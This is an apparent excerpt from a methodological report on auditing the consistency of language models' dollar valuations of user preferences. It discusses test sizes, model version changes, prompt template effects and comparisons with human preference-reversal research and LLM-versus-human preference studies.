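| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, flights | 20 utterances × 10 templates × 38 queries × 2 calls | 15,200 |
| Main test, flights | 59 utterances × 38 queries × 15 calls | 33,630 |
| Both stages, flights | | 48,830 |
| Both stages, all three domains | | 128,500 |

Ford and colleagues made 4,500 calls to each model across the three domains, so the full design would require almost 29 times as many. A developer who could accept a 10% failure rate would need only 29 passes, which would cut the main test for flights to 16,530 calls.

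However, a model that really is consistent could still fail if every utterance must pass. If each test has an 80% chance of confirming that the model is consistent, the chance that all 59 do so is about two in a million. Even at 99% for each test, it is only 55%. The researchers could make each test more reliable with more calls, or they could allow for an occasional failure. Testing 93 utterances and allowing one failure would keep the upper limit at 5%, but would require 53,010 calls for flights.

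A study could use fewer tests if it estimated how the persistent lack of fit varies between utterances instead of counting passes. If the lack of fit averaged $8 with a standard deviation of $3, a limit of $15 would be more than two standard deviations above the average, so few utterances should exceed it. This method uses more of the information in each test, but the answer depends on assumptions about the rare, poorly fitting utterances that a small sample is likely to miss.

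### When the model changes

Researchers can't sample at random from model versions that don't exist yet, which is another reason to treat the model as fixed and limit the claim to the version they tested. It isn't always clear which version that is. Ford and colleagues recorded the date and the model name they sent to each provider, but they have no permanent identifier for the exact model behind the name. If a provider later changed that model without renaming it, someone who repeated the audit could get different results and not know why.

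Changing the model can change the results a great deal. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models from different providers scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in an average score came from differences between the texts. The rest came from the models, including differences in how they scored particular texts. Two successive versions from one company may be more alike, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

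A developer could therefore repeat the main test whenever the provider announces a new version, and send a small fixed set of queries every week to catch unannounced changes. One flight utterance with its 38 queries would take 570 calls. Reusing the 59 held-out utterances makes the comparison between versions more precise, because differences can't come from a new sample of users. But if the developer has adjusted the template after seeing how the model handled those utterances, they are no longer held out, and the developer needs a new sample to support a new claim about users in general.

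### Does only the deployed template matter?

A developer might object that most of this is unnecessary because the product uses only one template. Its users will never see the other 58, and an average over wordings doesn't describe the product they use.

This is right if the question is what the deployed template returns on average. The template is then a fixed effect, and fifteen calls to it give a standard error of $7.7 in the earlier example. Calls to other wordings would be wasted. The developer can skip the template comparisons in the pilot and use the same template throughout the main test. But the developer doesn't write the utterances, so those still have to come from a sample of users.

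The objection is weaker when the stored number is meant to be what the user would pay. That amount doesn't depend on how the developer phrased the question. Suppose it is θ, and the averages under equally good wordings have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of $20. The average squared error over those wordings is

20² + (m − θ)²,

which can't be less than 20². A developer who picks one of them without evidence about users should therefore expect a typical error of at least $20, however precisely the product's own template has been measured. One who has compared several templates with people's answers may have found a better one, and then the $20 doesn't apply.

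Developers also change templates, for example to add a field or shorten the prompt. If wording hardly affected the answers in the pilot, a small edit needs only a brief check. But if the pilot answers varied by $20 across wordings, values stored before the edit may not be comparable with those collected after it.

A product can also average over several templates. With the same figures, five calls to one wording give a standard error of $24.1, and one call to each of five wordings gives $16.1. Blumer and colleagues tried something similar by taking the majority choice across their 50 prompts for each pair. For names, only 7% of the majority's choices contradicted the best single ranking, against 10% to 28% for nearly all of the prompts individually. For numbers, the majority did worse, at 17%. Averaging can't correct an error that every wording shares. If all five templates lead the model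 to overestimate what travellers will pay by $50, the average will also be $50 too high.

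## Are people more consistent, and do the model's numbers match theirs?

We can detect an error like that $50 overestimate only by comparing the model's answers with people's own. But people also contradict themselves when researchers ask about the same preference in two ways. If a traveller's answers would fail the audit, it may seem unfair to fault a model for failing it, and it isn't obvious which of her answers the model should match.

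### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known contradiction comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

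In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone with stable values should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

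The table shows how often the choices and prices conflicted in all three experiments, as a percentage of all pairs.

| Experiment | Price requested | Played for money? | Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, 6 pairs | Lowest selling price | No | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, 49 pairs | Highest buying price | No | 27.1% | 12.7% |
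| 14 students, 6 pairs | Lowest selling price | Yes | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The second experiment is the closest to the audit's item query, because participants stated the most they would pay. Using buying prices reduced the predicted reversals but didn't eliminate them.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for why people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In the third experiment, students answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the third. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his answers. Even if we average his prices, as the audit averages replies, he priced the long shot about 167 points higher than the safer bet.

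Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets. Their second experiment supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the long shot higher, but no more of them chose it. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

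### Filling in the missing price

The method of answering also affects people's answers when no odds are involved. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. An offer-pair query is a matching task.

One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes. The first would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the first, which saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and supplied the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme.

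The most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes this effect to the purpose of the task. Choosing requires people to tell the options apart, while matching requires them to make the options equal.

P2 compares a matching answer with two dollar valuations and involves no choice, so these results don't excuse the models' failures on it. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favour the option that is better on the most important attribute less often in matching and valuation tasks than when they choose. People might therefore show a large gap between choosing and either of the other tasks, but a much smaller one between matching and valuation.

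The rates aren't comparable either. Choices and prices conflicted in 37% to 46% of the gambling pairs, and supported reversals occurred in 2% to 12.5% of the audit's P2 comparisons. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs to produce reversals, and the gambles in each pair had nearly equal expected values, whereas the audit included offers that were far apart in value and counted a reversal only when the averages clearly favoured different offers.

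### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

People can also give consistent answers that depend on an irrelevant number. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy each of several products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with digits in the highest fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth.

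Yet almost all of them valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better of two wines above the other. The digits partly determined how high their prices were overall, but the relative values were sensible, so both the higher and the lower prices could pass a consistency test. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak anchoring when they repeated the test with common goods.

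### How much of the inconsistency is noise?

Some apparent contradictions arise because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Ford and colleagues cite *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) for the finding that gross violations of transitivity are rare once researchers model this variation.

Suppose a traveller ranks three flights in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, even though every choice followed a transitive ranking.

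Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so the choices' probabilities can't add up to more than 2, however often she changes her mind. In the example they add up to exactly 2. A real cycle would give a higher total. If each probability were 0.9, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of transitive rankings could explain.

People's rankings may therefore be more orderly than their individual choices suggest, but the dollar amounts they give can still conflict with those rankings. The student in the interview always chose the safer bet and always priced the long shot higher, so he was consistent within each method, but his prices contradicted his choices.

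### Which answer should the model match?

If people work out a value only when asked, and the question affects the result, what they say may not correspond to a single true dollar amount. For example, a traveller might give the answers in the first row of this table. Flight X costs $200 and flight Y costs $300.

| | Item query, X | Item query, Y | Offer-pair query, X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | $260 | $340 | +$10 |
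| Model A | $260 | $340 | +$10 |
| Model B | $360 | $440 | −$20 |

Her answers about the individual items imply −$20 for the pair, so she is inconsistent by $30. Model A reproduces all three of her answers, so it would fail the audit. Model B would pass, although it gets every answer wrong. Inconsistency shows that a model has at least one answer wrong only if the traveller's own preferences fit a quasi-linear utility function, and hers do not.

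Despite Model A's fidelity, the developer still has to decide which kind of answer the software should use to book, because the two kinds favour different flights. One option is to show the traveller both flights and let her choose.

A developer might also prefer a model that doesn't copy every human inconsistency. Few travellers would want their spending limit to depend on their social security number. People's inconsistency is a defence of the models only if the models contradict themselves in similar ways. A model that contradicts itself about hotels but not about flights isn't imitating people if people do the reverse.

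### From a paragraph of tastes to a ranking

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested how well a model can infer a person's preferences from what they write. They recruited 781 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each worker described the tasks they liked and disliked, as guidance for a friend who would choose tasks for them. One asked for tasks that worked on a phone and took less than 25 minutes. The workers then ranked 50 tasks and could earn a bonus if their description matched their ranking.

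A language model received each worker's description and top-ranked task, and picked the task that seemed to suit the worker least. These two tasks had utilities of 1 and 0. For each other task, the model gave the probability *p* at which the worker would be indifferent between doing that task for certain and entering a lottery with a chance *p* of the best task and 1 − *p* of the worst. The task's utility is then

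p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The resulting rankings were much closer to the workers' own than random rankings were, but the workers' rankings were unreliable. Sorting 50 randomly ordered tasks usually takes at least 39 moves, yet the average worker's final list was only about 19 moves from its random starting order. Most workers had arranged their favourites and left much of the rest alone.

The model agreed more closely with workers who had moved more tasks. Rusak and colleagues infer that the comparison probably understates the model's accuracy. That is plausible, but workers who took more care over the ranking may also have written clearer descriptions.

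Two days later, 704 of the workers chose between tasks that different allocation methods had assigned to them. One method used the model's utilities, another used the worker's own ranking, and a third used the worker's application for a single task. When workers' tastes overlapped little, about 45% chose the task from their application, about 35% chose the one from their ranking, and fewer chose the one from the model's utilities. When tastes overlapped heavily, a larger share chose the model-based task, but the task from the worker's ranking was the most popular. The abstract's claim that participants preferred the model-based matches to simpler alternatives under heavy competition goes further than these results. The allocation methods also differed in how they resolved competition, so the choices don't isolate the quality of the model's utilities.

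This tests agreement with individual workers, and the model had no information about how each worker had ranked the other 49 tasks. Rusak and colleagues suggest that the descriptions could also be used for tasks outside the set of 50, but they didn't test any. They compared rankings, so the agreement they found doesn't show that the sizes of the utilities were right. None of those utilities were in dollars.

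### GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's answers with those of American adults. They wrote 28 life stories and varied details such as income and age at death. They then asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, and weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the adult population. The analysis covers 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs, with instructions to answer as an adult American.

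The table shows how often each source agreed with a person's choice, calculated from the correlations they report.

| Source | Agreement with the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 74% |

The last row lets us estimate how noisy people's answers are. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random some fraction ν of the time and otherwise follows a fixed preference. The correlation between two attempts is then (1 − ν)². They measured a correlation of 0.489, which makes ν about 30%. GPT-5.4 behaved as if it answered at random 6% to 9% of the time.

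The model beat another person partly because it was less noisy and partly because it tended to side with the majority. It identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, though each estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. On average, a fifth of people really prefer the less popular life of each pair, and an assistant that always follows the majority will be wrong about them.

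The study also puts a monetary value on each feature by comparing its effect on choices with the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuation of a longer life was 44% above the human one, and its valuation of avoiding hardship at work was 32% below. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the 95% interval for longevity runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it, so the model's valuation could be almost the same as the human one or nearly double it.

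Reasoning improved the predictions of people's choices but made the valuations worse. The valuation of longevity rose to 126% above the human one. A developer who picked a model setting because it predicted choices well could therefore get less accurate dollar values.

All of these valuations are averages, so matching them doesn't show that a model is right about one traveller. The same is true of the 2015 guests' figures that Reusens and colleagues used for scale. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that they can't establish whether a model reveals the preferences of specific individuals, but one of their additional tests is relevant to this question. They gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and ratings of statements such as "Living a long life is very important to me." These ratings are a little like a preference utterance.

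With all this information, agreement rose from 66% to 68% when the model answered directly and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned. The details changed the model's choices, but the new choices matched the individuals hardly any better. If people answer at random 30% of the time, a predictor that knew each person's fixed preference would agree with 85% of their choices, so there was room for improvement.

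The human results were unpublished when the researchers queried GPT-5.4, so it couldn't have learned them in training. But the researchers estimated people's and the model's valuations from the same 28 basic stories, and didn't check whether those valuations predicted choices about other lives.

### Putting the audit's queries to people

Neither study asked people the audit's questions. Ford and colleagues propose having people who supply a preference description answer the same item and offer-pair queries as the model, which would show whether either kind of query recovers the values those people state. Running the whole audit on people and models would also show whose answers are less consistent and whether both fail on the same comparisons.

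People can't answer a question 15 times without remembering what they said, whereas each of the audit's calls started afresh. One solution is to divide the questions among many travellers who all say that the same utterance describes them. If every traveller has a quasi-linear utility function, their average answer to an offer-pair query is

[average U(y) − q] − [average U(x) − p],

which is quasi-linear too. Researchers could therefore assign queries at random, average the answers and calculate the lack of fit, T, just as for a model.

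This would take a large sample, because travellers differ. If their answers to a query had a standard deviation of $100, it would take 400 answers to get an average with a standard error of $5. A flight group has 38 queries, so about 3,000 travellers would have to answer five each. Contradictions in individual travellers' answers could also cancel out in the averages. A smaller group should therefore answer both kinds of query about the same few flights, a few weeks apart, and repeat some questions so that researchers can measure the noise in the answers.

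Measuring fidelity requires a further adjustment, because travellers who share an utterance, like Ana and Ben, get the same answer from the model. If such travellers' values for a flight have a standard deviation of $60, even the best single answer will typically miss by $60. Suppose the model's average answer typically misses by $75. Then

75² − 60² = 45²,

so the model's average is $45 away from the travellers' average. A better model could remove that part of the error, but not the rest.
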